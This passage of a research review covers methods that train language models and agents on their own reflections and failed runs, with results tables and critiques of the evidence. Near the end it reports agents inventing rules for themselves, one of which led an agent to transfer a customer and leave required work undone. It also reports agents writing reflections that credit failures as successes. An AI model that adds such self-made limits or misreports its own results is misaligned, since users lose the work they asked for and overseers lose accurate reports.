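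The team also tested the method on a broad set of maths and science questions, using Qwen2.5-7B. With 1,000 training examples, SkillFactory followed by reinforcement learning averaged 42.1% on four difficult tests, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 33.5% with a teacher's solutions. With 10,000 examples, SkillFactory fell to 40.6%, while the teacher's solutions reached 42.5%. Sprague and colleagues think the model picks up the habits early, whereas a teacher's solutions keep adding knowledge. For this test, they gave the model hints to the right answers on hard questions, so it didn't produce all of the data unaided.

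### Rewarding only the reflection

The simplest way to use a reflection and then discard it is to improve the training data with it. In *Re-ReST*, a 2024 method by Dou, Yang and colleagues, a second model called the reflector reads an agent's poor attempt and feedback from the environment, such as unit-test results, and writes a better attempt. SFT then trains the agent on its own successes and the improved attempts that pass the check, but not on writing reflections. The method resembles STaR, except that it uses feedback instead of the correct answer to help produce better attempts.

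*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) rewards only the model's reflection, whereas SCoRe rewards its answers. When the model fails a task, it writes a reflection and tries again. If the retry succeeds, training makes the reflection more probable and leaves the tokens of both answers out of the update.

The update compares several reflections with one another. If r is 1 when a retry succeeds and 0 when it fails, each reflection gets a weight of

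A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model writes eight reflections on a failure and two lead to a right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two useful reflections get a weight of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write reflections like the useful two and less likely to write ones like the other six. If all eight retries fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

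Bensal and colleagues trained models on Countdown and on function calling, in which a model chooses a software tool and fills in its parameters. A model retried a task only if its first attempt failed. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these models.

| Task | Model | First try, before | Second try, before | First try, after | Second try, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
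| | Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 |

First tries improved considerably, although training never rewarded them. Across all the models trained on function calling, second-try accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points, of which 7.8 came from better first tries. On Countdown, the average rise was 16.0 points, of which 12.3 came from better first tries. The models also got better at correcting their failures. The smallest Countdown model fixed 4.5% of its failures before training and 15.5% afterwards, even though the failures that remained were probably harder.

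The researchers suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general, but their tests on other tasks give little support for this. Scores on four common benchmarks, including grade-school and competition maths, mostly changed by less than a point, and the largest changes were drops of about two points in a model trained on Countdown. The researchers were testing whether the training did damage, and it did little, but better general reasoning should have raised some of the scores.

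In function calling, the smallest model chose the wrong tool in 33.9% of cases before training and 21.3% after, while parameter errors stayed at 25.3%. A narrower explanation for this pattern is that learning to write better reflections also improves the first choice of tool. A useful reflection on a wrong tool probably includes the kind of tool the request needs, and the same model weights produce both the reflection and the first answer. The main comparison is with untrained models, so it is unclear whether rewarding right answers directly would have worked as well.

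### Experiential Reinforcement Learning, step by step

A model that has learned to use a reflection still has to write one each time. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL), add a step that trains the model to do without it. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent has eight moves to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The grid consists of letters, and the model has to work out what they mean. A is the agent, B the goal, C a hole and D safe ice. Here is an invented example:

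```
A D D
C D C
D D B
```

1. *First attempt.* The model moves down and falls into a hole. The environment reports the fall in words and gives a reward of 0. The program updates the model by reinforcement learning on this attempt.
2. *Reflection.* Because the attempt failed, the model reads the record of it, along with an earlier reflection that proved useful, and writes new advice: "C is a hole. Go around it to reach B."
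3. *Second attempt.* The model starts again with the advice in its prompt. It moves right, down, down and right, reaches the goal and gets a reward of 1.
4. *Second update.* The program applies reinforcement learning to the second attempt and to the reflection, which receives the same reward. It also stores successful reflections for later tasks.
5. *Internalisation.* The program deletes the advice from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the successful second attempt.

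The last step minimises −log P(y₂ | x) whenever y₂ earned a reward, where x is the original task and y₂ is the second attempt. The advice helped to produce y₂ but is missing from x, so the model has to learn to make the same moves from the grid alone. Agent-Reflex deletes its recovery rules for the same reason. At test time, the ERL model makes one attempt, without feedback or reflection.

In the grid games, the model is prompted to write a rulebook covering what the symbols mean, what the moves do, and which strategies are good, which is broader than a diagnosis of one mistake. This kind of reflection is well suited to deletion because the rules are the same on every grid and the model can store them in its parameters. An instruction like "subtract two" would be much less useful to store because it applies to a single word problem.

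Shi and colleagues first had the model reflect on both successful and failed attempts. It sometimes wrote shortcuts that worked only for the current task, and training became unstable, so they limited reflection to failed attempts.

The table compares ERL with ordinary reinforcement learning. The grid-game scores are the share of games won. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia passages, and answers can receive partial credit. In the version without reflection, the model reads the full record of its first attempt and a general instruction to do better.

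| Task | Model | Ordinary RL | ERL | ERL without reflection | ERL without stored reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

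ERL did better in all six cases, though it generated fewer attempts of each kind per task to keep the computation similar. Removing the written reflections lowered every score, but they account for only part of the most striking result, Qwen's gain on Sokoban. Without them, Qwen still rose from 0.06 to 0.59 by retrying with the first attempt in view and learning from the successes.

The games also favour the method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that almost never wins gets almost no reward to learn from, and a model is more likely to be in that position when the rules are withheld. A developer who knows the rules could put them in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how much of ERL's advantage would remain. The gains were smaller on HotpotQA, where partial credit gives ordinary reinforcement learning more reward to learn from. Storing reflections can also lower performance.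 OLMo-3 did slightly better on Sokoban without stored reflections, perhaps because storing them kept early, mistaken advice in use.

### Letting the reflection grade or guide new attempts

ERL's last step trains the model on an attempt that it wrote with help and might hardly ever write alone. Such data is partly off-policy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can make training unstable. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, avoid this by using the reflection to grade an unaided attempt. The model first writes two to five short points about an earlier attempt at a problem. It then makes a new attempt without seeing them. Finally, the same model reads the points, the problem and the new attempt, and the program calculates how probable each token has become. The score for token t is

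rₜ = log P(yₜ | reflection, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

In the notebook problem, suppose the model gives "One" a probability of 0.60 without the reflection and 0.15 with it. If the new attempt begins with "One", that token scores log(0.15/0.60) = −1.39. If it begins with "Two", whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.80, the token scores +0.98. Training then makes the high-scoring tokens more probable when the reflection is absent. A long attempt gets a score for every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. However, if the reflection misdiagnoses the error, the scores would penalise the wrong tokens.

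With Qwen3-8B, SRPO reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 68.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and by the researchers' count it used about a quarter of the computation. Replacing the reflection with a plain retry gave 65.8%, and training on attempts written with the reflection in view gave 68.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 5.3 points is between one and two problems. The researchers also mention an "AIME'24 training set", which leaves some doubt about how well they separated training from testing. Their agent results don't have this problem. Removing the reflection lowered success in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 64.7% to 54.2%.

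In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) remove the aid gradually. They collected 69,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions that an automatic checker had marked wrong. Early in training, the model sees one of these solutions in some of its eight attempts at each problem, with an instruction to find and fix the errors. In the other attempts, it sees only the problem. The share of attempts that include a failed solution falls smoothly to zero, and the reward depends only on the final answer throughout training.

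For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 37.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 42.4%. More than half of the gain came from one test, Minerva, while accuracy on MATH-500 didn't change. On three tests outside maths, the average rose from 20.9% to 40.0%, which Bi and colleagues attribute to general reasoning ability. Most of that rise came from ARC-Challenge, a set of mainly four-option science questions, where the score went from 22.5% to 65.4%. Since 22.5% is worse than random guessing, answer format probably explains part of the gain here too. The 11.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro is better evidence of transfer.

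Seeing R1's failed solution helped the model much more than seeing its own, and seeing a weaker model's failed solution made the model worse. R1's solutions contained more valid reasoning before the first error, so part of the benefit came from a stronger model's help with the problem. Some of the supposedly failed solutions may also have been correct, as in Tian and colleagues' data.

### What changes when the model drops the reflection

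A model that keeps reflecting after training generates extra text for each problem. On four-number Countdown puzzles, the SkillFactory model wrote an average of 2.3 answers and 7.1 reflections per problem. ERL limits this extra text to training, where each failed task needs a reflection and a second attempt, and the finished model answers once. Late in ReflectRL's training, answers were about half as long as with ordinary reinforcement learning (420 tokens compared with over 800), which also made each training step faster.

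The extra length can be worthwhile. When Sprague and colleagues made their model continue beyond its usual limit of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on harder Countdown rose from 17.5% to 22.8%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning alone gained only 1.2 points. Dropping the reflection still leaves the option of using one later. With three rounds of self-refinement, the SRPO model improved from 73.3% to 78.5% on AIME 2024.

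The two approaches also teach different things. SkillFactory teaches a model to check its answer and try again, which it can do on unfamiliar problems if it can judge its own answers to them. ERL's internalisation step teaches the conclusion a past reflection led to. After enough Frozen Lake games, the model avoids the letter C, which marks a hole. If C became safe and D marked the hole, that lesson would be wrong, and a model that answers only once couldn't discover the change. Shi and colleagues tested new grids with the old letters, so their results don't show how well the model would adapt to changed letters.

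When a reflection is kept in the output, readers can see which answer the model rejected and the reason it gave. SkillFactory marks attempts and reflections with separate tags. An ERL model's output shows only the successful moves, and the failure it learned from appears only in the training records, if the developer kept them. Reinforcement learning can also remove visible checks without anyone intending it. Early in the Countdown experiment, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

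## Agents trained on their failed runs

When the model in ERL's grid game fell into a hole, the program could restart the game. Failures are harder to reuse when an agent spends fifty steps repairing code or filling in forms. Most of those steps may have been sound, and some have changed files or records that later steps depend on.

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a blue cotton shirt in size L. It searches for one, opens a suitable product, selects size M, checks the delivery date and pays. To make a training example from this run, researchers have to find the wrong step (the third), return the shop to its state just before that step, and let the agent select size L and finish the purchase. The correct purchase confirms their diagnosis of the error, which would otherwise be only plausible.

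### Returning to the moment before the mistake

The simplest way to restore an environment is to restart it and repeat the earlier actions. This works only if the environment responds the same way each time. WebShop, the simulated online shop, draws prices and price limits at random when it starts, so the experiments in *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) use a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. Replaying the earlier actions then reproduced every page exactly at all 180 positions in the study. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a snapshot instead. It pauses the agent's virtual machine and saves its running state before the verifier starts, so that the verifier's tests leave no trace in the saved state. Neither method can undo an email the agent has sent to a real customer.

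Runs from the same state can end differently because the agent picks its actions partly at random. The agent can also make a new mistake after a good repair, so the result of testing a repair depends partly on the model that carries it out. In a trial for *Repairs for Whom?* with 30 shopping instructions, only 7% of runs earned the full reward, and the researchers switched their main measure from complete success to the reward, which gives partial credit.

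### The replay test in the Agent Error Dataset

A research team at Apodex collected more than 50,000 failed agent runs in the Agent Error Dataset and tested many of the proposed repairs by executing them. The figures here come from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 科技行者, *AI智能体会犯错，但没人认真记录过这5万次失败* (2026). The runs cover 33 task environments, 23 models and 19 families of agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools and records its history. All the failures arose in ordinary use and none were inserted by the team, which avoids the mismatch between artificial and natural errors that Wu and colleagues found.

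The diagnosis of each failure identifies the wrong step, gives a reason and proposes a better action. It must also cite evidence from the record of the run. Of 11,116 attempted diagnoses, 6,381 (57%) passed this check. Passing shows that the diagnosis refers to something that happened, but not that the step it identifies caused the failure.

To test the cause, the team restores the state just before the step and starts two runs from it, one with the proposed repair and one with the original action. Both runs use the same model, tools and computing budget. In 3,062 such pairs, the repair led to success 51.1% of the time and the original action 18.4% of the time.

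The repair succeeded in 1,564 pairs, and in 470 of these (30.1%) the original action succeeded too. The other numbers in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Original action succeeds | Original action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repair succeeds | 470 | 1,094 |
| Repair fails | about 93 | about 1,405 |

Cases in which only the repair succeeded were almost 12 times as common as cases in which only the original action succeeded. The two would be about equally common if the repairs made no difference, so the repairs clearly helped overall. But a team that kept every diagnosis followed by a successful retry would have included 470 cases in which the supposedly wrong action could also lead to success. In the shopping example, this might happen if the purchase failed because a page did not load but the diagnosis blamed the search terms.

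Most filters in earlier experiments had no such control. ReflectEvo kept a reflection if the next answer was right, although the untrained models often did about as well when they retried without a reflection.

A single rerun of the original action can miss a lucky success. If that action leads to success half the time, the rerun will fail half the time and make the diagnosis look confirmed.

The Apodex team also tried several repairs for a failure until one passed. Repairs selected this way succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the original action. This larger gap is weaker evidence for the diagnoses, because choosing a repair after seeing it pass also favors repairs that passed by luck.

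*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), on agents that operate a computer across several applications, gives the model up to 24 tries to recover from an inserted error. The first eight tries come with a hint that identifies the wrong step, the next eight add the observation that conflicts with it, and the last eight also name the affected rows of data. If all 24 fail, a teacher model gets one try. The model itself produced 6,724 of the 8,577 accepted runs. A model with only a 5% chance of recovering without any hint would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries, so an accepted run is little evidence that the hint was useful.

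How much a lucky retry matters depends on what the model is trained to write. If the training text contains only the successful actions, they still complete the task, even if the model found them by luck. If the text includes the reflection as a target, the model learns to blame a step that may have been harmless.

### Four ways to train on the same failures

The Apodex team used its data to compare four training recipes. The table applies them to the shirt purchase.

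| Recipe | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | a successful run up to some step | the next action in that run |
| Preventive repair | the search and the product page | select size L |
| Correction | the search, the product page, the choice of size M and the shop's response | select size L |
| Correction with reflection | the same as for correction | a remark that M was the wrong size, then select size L |

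The team trained and tested models in six development environments, and the results differed sharply among them. In WebShop-lite, a simplified version of WebShop, training with corrections beat training on successes alone by 6.67 points. In TextQuest, a text adventure, every recipe that used repairs did worse than training on successes alone, by almost 10 points in the worst case. 科技行者 reports that both the gain and the losses were statistically significant.

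The difference may be related to the number of steps the models used. Runs became shorter in WebShop-lite, while many of the new failures in TextQuest came from reaching the step limit, possibly because the models spent too many steps on corrections. Repeating the TextQuest test with a higher limit would show whether the models were failing at the task or only running out of steps.

The team then tried preventive repair in two full-sized environments: ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ScienceWorld. Success fell by 5.22 points in ALFWorld and 9.33 in ScienceWorld, compared with the same model before any training. This is worse than the TextQuest result, which was measured against a model trained on successes. The team could not establish the cause.

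So an action can be right in its own run and still do harm as training data. Training on repairs helped in Jeong and colleagues' ScienceWorld test, where the trained model wrote only the repairs. In the Apodex test, the trained model had to do the whole task, so any damage to its ordinary behaviour lowered the score.

### Teaching a model to find the wrong step

Replaying every step of a long run would take a lot of compute, so most projects need a model that can identify which steps to check. *AgentDebug* emphasises that an early mistake can cause a string of later ones. The step at which a run visibly fails may therefore be far from the one that needs changing. *AgentDebug* classifies errors by whether they arise in memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system.

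The Apodex team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on diagnoses from 1,656 tasks. On new failures, the model picked the same step as the team's reference labels in 63.6% of cases, up from 47.2% before training. Agreement rose steadily with the amount of training data, starting at 53.1% with 240 tasks. Much larger models, including Claude Opus 5 (54.7%) and GPT-6 Astra (50.7%), agreed with the labels less often than the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B.

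These larger models had not trained on the team's labels. When several steps contribute to a failure, someone has to decide which one to blame, and the small model may have learned how the team decides. The test failures also came largely from the same environments and frameworks as the training data.

Two outside tests gave mixed results. On Who&When, accuracy rose from 25.5% to between 32.6% and 34.8% over three training runs. On TrajErrBench, accuracy started at 18.7% and ended between 15.4% and 21.0%, and two of the three runs ended below the starting point. The team also found tasks that appeared in both the training and test data. After it removed them, the improvement shrank and its confidence interval included zero.

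*RecordRoute* (2026) reports better transfer to new tasks. Its error locator identified the exact step that went wrong in an average of 78.8% of cases when trained on 15 benchmarks and tested on a sixteenth, with each benchmark held out in turn. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar agent frameworks, averaging 55.0%, compared with 44.4% for an earlier method. The locator's accuracy was 49.0% when every run, rather than every framework, counted equally, compared with 49.4% for a rule that always blamed the last step.

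A locator can therefore score well by guessing from position alone if the test's mistakes fall at predictable steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark designed to prevent this. It uses natural failures in software engineering, computer use and science, and humans checked the first mistake in each failed run. The mistakes are spread across different steps, so guessing the same position every time doesn't work. Some runs contain no mistake, so the benchmark also measures false alarms. These matter because a training pipeline that "repairs" a correct step at best wastes a replay.

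### Three constructions compared

Three projects from 2026 turn failed runs into training data in different ways.

| | Counterfactual Distillation | Agent-Reflex | ReTerm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the new attempt starts | an earlier decision | just before the first wrong step, or the beginning | the end of the failed run |
| Who acts in the new attempt | the same model | the same model | a stronger teacher |
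| Help during the new attempt | the model's own reflection | a recovery rule from an analyser model | a detailed recovery procedure |
| Help in the training text | none | none, except in examples with a simulated user's correction | a short notice that the attempt failed |

None of the three reruns the original action as a control, though this matters less because they mostly delete the reflection or rule before training.

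### Rewinding to an earlier decision

In *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the agent reviews its run at regular intervals and after a failure. It identifies a step where it went wrong and writes a short piece of advice. The program then resets the environment, replays the actions before that step and lets the agent choose again, this time with the advice. The agent may reflect on the new run and branch again, so a single task can produce a tree of attempts.

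The researchers remove the advice before training, as in ERL's last step, so the model learns to take the new action from the original history alone. Ge and colleagues add a second loss on complete successful runs to keep the model from losing skills it already has.

They apply the method to models already trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of tasks Qwen2.5-7B solves in a single try and the percentage it solves at least once in 128 independent tries. The model receives no advice during these tests.

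| Task | Tries | Reinforcement learning (RL) | Longer RL | RL, then distillation | RL alternating with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1 | 67.5 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| | 128 | 85.4 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| Sokoban | 1 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 78.7 |
| | 128 | 68.0 | 75.2 | 78.4 | 81.2 |

A single round of distillation helps mainly when the model has many tries. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned new ways of acting, whereas reinforcement learning mostly makes it repeat what already works. On competition programming problems, distillation raised a 72-billion-parameter model's success rate in 128 tries from 37.0% to 47.9% but lowered its success rate in one try from 20.5% to 17.1%.

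Much of the improvement in the table disappears when distillation is compared with longer reinforcement learning, a stricter baseline. With 128 tries, distillation's advantage shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.6 on WebShop and from 10.4 to 3.2 on Sokoban. With a single try, longer reinforcement learning beats one round of distillation on both tasks. Alternating the two works best on every measure. That version also trains the model to write the reflections that led to success, so the gain does not come from the corrected actions alone.

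Two ablations (tests that remove one part of a method) show more clearly what the training examples contribute. In one, Ge and colleagues left the advice in the training text and kept the corrected actions the same. Success in 128 tries fell from 89.2% to 84.8% on WebShop, slightly below the model before distillation, and from 78.4% to 72.0% on Sokoban. A model that always sees the advice during training evidently learns less about how to act without it.

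The other ablation is close to the usual comparison with success-only fine-tuning. On ScienceWorld, a model trained only on successful runs, including those found by branching, solved 59.3% of tasks within 128 tries. Adding the corrected actions raised this to 62.0%, and two other models gained 2.0 and 4.7 points. Single-try success hardly changed, so the corrections helped the models solve more tasks when given many tries but did not make them more reliable.

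Ge and colleagues trained on competition problems and tested on MBPP's short Python tasks. Reinforcement learning alone lowered Llama3-70B's MBPP score by 4.2 points, while the model trained with distillation scored higher than it had originally. This is fairly near transfer, since both sets are programming problems.

### Reflections on an expert's choices

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) takes its corrections from expert demonstrations instead. In its self-reflection arm, an agent follows a demonstration, tries other actions along the way and observes the results. It then explains in writing why the expert's action was better, and is trained with SFT on both the explanation and the expert's action. The agent doesn't have to discover the right action, but someone has to supply the demonstrations.

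For this reason, Ge and colleagues left the self-reflection arm out of their main comparison. They built their own version of the project's other arm, which trains a model to predict how the environment will respond, and followed it with reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-7B, this version solved 72.2% of ALFWorld tasks in a single try, compared with 67.5% for Counterfactual Distillation. Given 128 tries, it solved 92.9%, compared with 94.3%. The comparison doesn't measure how well training on explanations of an expert's choices works.

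*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains on even less. The agent uses the available feedback to explain its past attempts, and the loss covers only the explanation. Any improvement in its later actions must therefore be indirect.

### Recovery rules from several models

To collect the recovery rules for Agent-Reflex, Dong and colleagues built 557 simulated services, each with its own database and 60 tasks, and had nine models attempt the tasks. The researchers replaced some tool responses with error messages modelled on 24,510 real ones. The analyser model derived 1,170 rules from the resulting runs.

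After SFT on the resulting examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, where some runs contain tool errors. As in SRPO, the model also rescores its own actions, but here it can see a recovery rule when it does so.

Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2% to 58.6%. The best competing method for a model of this size reached 53.6% by training on many simulated environments, without reflections. The tasks for supervised fine-tuning came from the team's own services, so these results show transfer to new tools and tasks.

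The team also tested the models when tools failed. On customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, tool errors lowered the trained model's success rate from 62.1% to 38.4% and the untrained model's from 26.2% to 14.1%. The trained model kept 62% of its successes and the untrained one 54%. Most of the trained model's lead under tool errors came from being better at the tasks in general, since it would still have scored about 33% if it had kept only 54% of its successes. Better recovery seems to matter more on VitaBench, which covers services such as deliveries and travel. The trained model kept 54% of its successes there, and the untrained one kept 29%.

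Dong and colleagues removed each part of the training in turn. The scores are percentages, averaged over tests with tool errors and tests with difficult users.

| Training | τ²-Bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without continuations from the wrong step | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without restarts from the beginning | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without simulated users' corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
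| Without rescoring under the rules | 43.7 | 9.5 |

Removing the examples that continue from the agent's own wrong step hurt performance most on both tests. Some of that drop may have come from having less training data. Replacing those examples with the same number of ordinary successful runs would show how much came from losing practice in recovery.

### Continuing a failed session with a teacher

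In ReTerm, Xie and colleagues let Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks in a Linux terminal. After a failure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, takes over without rewinding, so it inherits any half-finished files and wrong settings. It reads the record of the session and is told that the attempt failed, but not which hidden tests it failed.

The teacher also gets a detailed procedure that requires it to inspect what the failed attempt left behind, reread the original task, look for the cause, and decide what to keep, repair or discard. The researchers keep recoveries that pass the verifier, then remove those with malformed commands, forbidden actions or pointless repetition, which leaves about 10,000. During SFT, the student model's context contains its own failed session and a short notice of the failure, and the loss covers only the teacher's tokens.

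A failed session can be a poor starting point because the agent may have deleted something it needs. But it is closer to what a deployed agent faces, since nobody will restore its machine to its state before the mistake.

Xie and colleagues follow SFT with reinforcement learning on new failures to keep the mistakes from going out of date. At each update, the model makes 16 attempts at each of eight ordinary tasks and two recovery tasks. A recovery task begins where one of the model's recent attempts failed, and a queue gives priority to the newest failures.

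On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, the untrained model solved 20.2%. SFT on the teacher's recoveries raised this to 25.8%, and the complete method reached 34.8%. Replacing the recovery version of reinforcement learning with the ordinary version gave 28.0%, or six fewer tasks than the complete method.

There is no comparison with SFT on the same teacher's successful runs from a clean start. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, even a stronger model's failed runs produced most of the improvement that its successful runs did. The 5.6-point gain from SFT may therefore come from what the student learned from DeepSeek about terminal work in general, rather than from the recoveries.

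The improvement carried over to other agent frameworks. On the same tasks, the trained model scored 14.6 points higher than the untrained one in the framework used for training and 6.7 to 12.4 points higher in three others. It also gained 11.0 points on spreadsheet tasks and 3.1 on programming in six languages, both outside the terminal. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 93.3%, or six more of its 30 problems. Maths problems involve no damaged files to repair, so this gain suggests that the training improved more than recovery from terminal errors. These tests compare only the untrained model with the finished one, so they don't show whether the gains came from the recovery data or the rest of the training.

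Xie and colleagues also measured recovery directly. A language model identified errors in the agents' runs and judged whether the agents overcame them, followed by a manual check. Agents trained with the complete method recovered more often from all five types of error than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Except for mistakes in using commands, however, they recovered from no more than 32% of the errors of any type. In these test runs, the agents had to notice errors by themselves, whereas during recovery training they received a notice that their attempt had failed.

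## Whether lessons from failures help on tasks the agent has not seen

Several agents in the last section improved on new tasks, but they had also learned from a teacher, from ordinary successful runs or through further reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues had their agents learn from failures alone. The agents fixed some of their failures, but the lessons rarely helped on new tasks and sometimes made the results worse.

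The models' weights stayed frozen, so the experiment tests what the reflections contain and how well a model follows them, but not how fine-tuning on the reflections would affect a model.

### Learning from failures alone

For each model, the researchers ran candidate tasks three times and kept those the model failed every time. The agent started without any lessons and worked through up to 200 of these tasks. It reflected on the record of the run and updated its lessons only after a failure. The agent saw error messages and page changes, but not the verifier's verdict on whether it had completed the task.

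They compared three ways of storing lessons:

- *ReasoningBank* keeps a growing collection of notes and retrieves those that seem relevant to the next task.
- *SkillOpt* keeps one document of instructions and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks.
- *Evo-Harness* keeps general strategies and procedures for particular kinds of task, and reviews new lessons in batches before adding them.

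The ten models ranged from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, though not every model ran with every store. The four environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), τ²-Bench (customer service), WebShop and WebArena. WebArena is a set of working websites that includes a shop, its administration pages, a forum and a site for software projects.

### Repair and unseen tasks

On WebArena, the agents retried the tasks they had failed and solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of them. On WebShop, which gives partial credit, they scored between 2.5 and 11.8 out of 100 on the retries. The table shows results on unseen tasks for some of the same agents, before and after they collected lessons.

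| Environment | Model | Store | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, forum | Qwen3.5-4B | ReasoningBank | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| WebArena, forum | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| WebArena, shop administration | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ReasoningBank | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | Evo-Harness | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1 | SkillOpt | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | SkillOpt | 21.6 | 32.2 |

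The last row is an exception. On WebArena, most agents ended no better than they started. Gains were also limited on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, and extending the ALFWorld run to 800 tasks did not help. SkillOpt's results fluctuated less than the others', probably because of its validation test.

Individual rows are weak evidence. The forum test has only 27 tasks, and each agent tried them once, so the fall from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks. The lack of improvement across so many combinations is more convincing.

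The repair rates may overstate how much the lessons help. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, three times during selection and once in the run it learns from. It would then still have a 10% chance of solving the task on the retry without any lesson.

### Four kinds of false lesson

Three annotators compared samples of the lessons with the runs they came from and found four common faults. The table gives the percentage of updates with each fault, as a range across environments and stores. One update can have several faults.

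| Fault | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure credited as success | An exhaustive search that used up all the steps becomes a recommended method. | 28–44 | 20–32 |
| Wrong cause | The agent takes filters on the wrong category page as proof that it is on the right one. | 31–53 | 25–39 |
| Lost conditions | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page". | 24–35 | 20–26 |
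| Harmful advice | The agent should hand a customer over to a human after three failed explanations, even if other repairs remain. | 33–43 | 23–27 |

The exhaustive search comes from an ALFWorld task in which the agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps checking ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its lesson, the agent credits the orderly search with finding the statue and advises finishing one type of container before starting another, even though this habit had used most of its steps. Hiding the verdict probably makes this fault more common, since an agent that knows it failed has less reason to praise its method.

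The rule about handing customers over seems to have hurt the agent's performance later. A customer asked exactly which buttons to press to turn on data roaming. The agent had planned to explain this, but then cited the rule and transferred the customer, leaving six required actions undone. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the run without the rule, so the agent might have failed anyway.

False lessons can also persist. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined Reflexion-type agents. In 16 household tasks where the agents were stuck, none of their 121 reflections mentioned the correct target object. The agents saved each reflection to memory and read it before their next attempt, so one mistaken account of the task led to another.

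A partly correct diagnosis may be no better than a wrong one. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents avoided a failure significantly more often when their reflection had noticed it, located the faulty step and identified the cause. Locating the faulty step was not by itself associated with avoiding the failure more often; if anything, the association was slightly negative. These are correlations, but they suggest that a model trained to find the faulty step, like those in the last section, also needs to explain the error correctly.

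### Why correct lessons did not help either

To find out whether false lessons explained the poor results, Zhao and colleagues removed every lesson they could not verify by hand. They tested this in five configurations, using Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness. Repair improved modestly in all five, but on unseen tasks, four of them still scored no higher than an agent with no lessons.

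The researchers found that even the correct lessons, like "subtract two" in the notebook problem, were tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

Even a correct lesson can do harm if the agent reads it when it doesn't apply. Suppose a warning against repeated searches raises success by 10 points on the 20% of tasks where the agent would otherwise repeat them, but lowers it by 4 points on the rest because it discourages useful searches. The average change is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 points. *Sentry* (2026) found, in WebShop with Qwen3.5-9B, that lessons the agent could always see did more harm when the failure was absent than good when it occurred. Showing the same lessons only after a monitor had diagnosed the failure worked better.

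Zhao and colleagues' test was especially likely to have this problem because the lessons came from tasks the model always failed, while the unseen tasks included many it could already solve.

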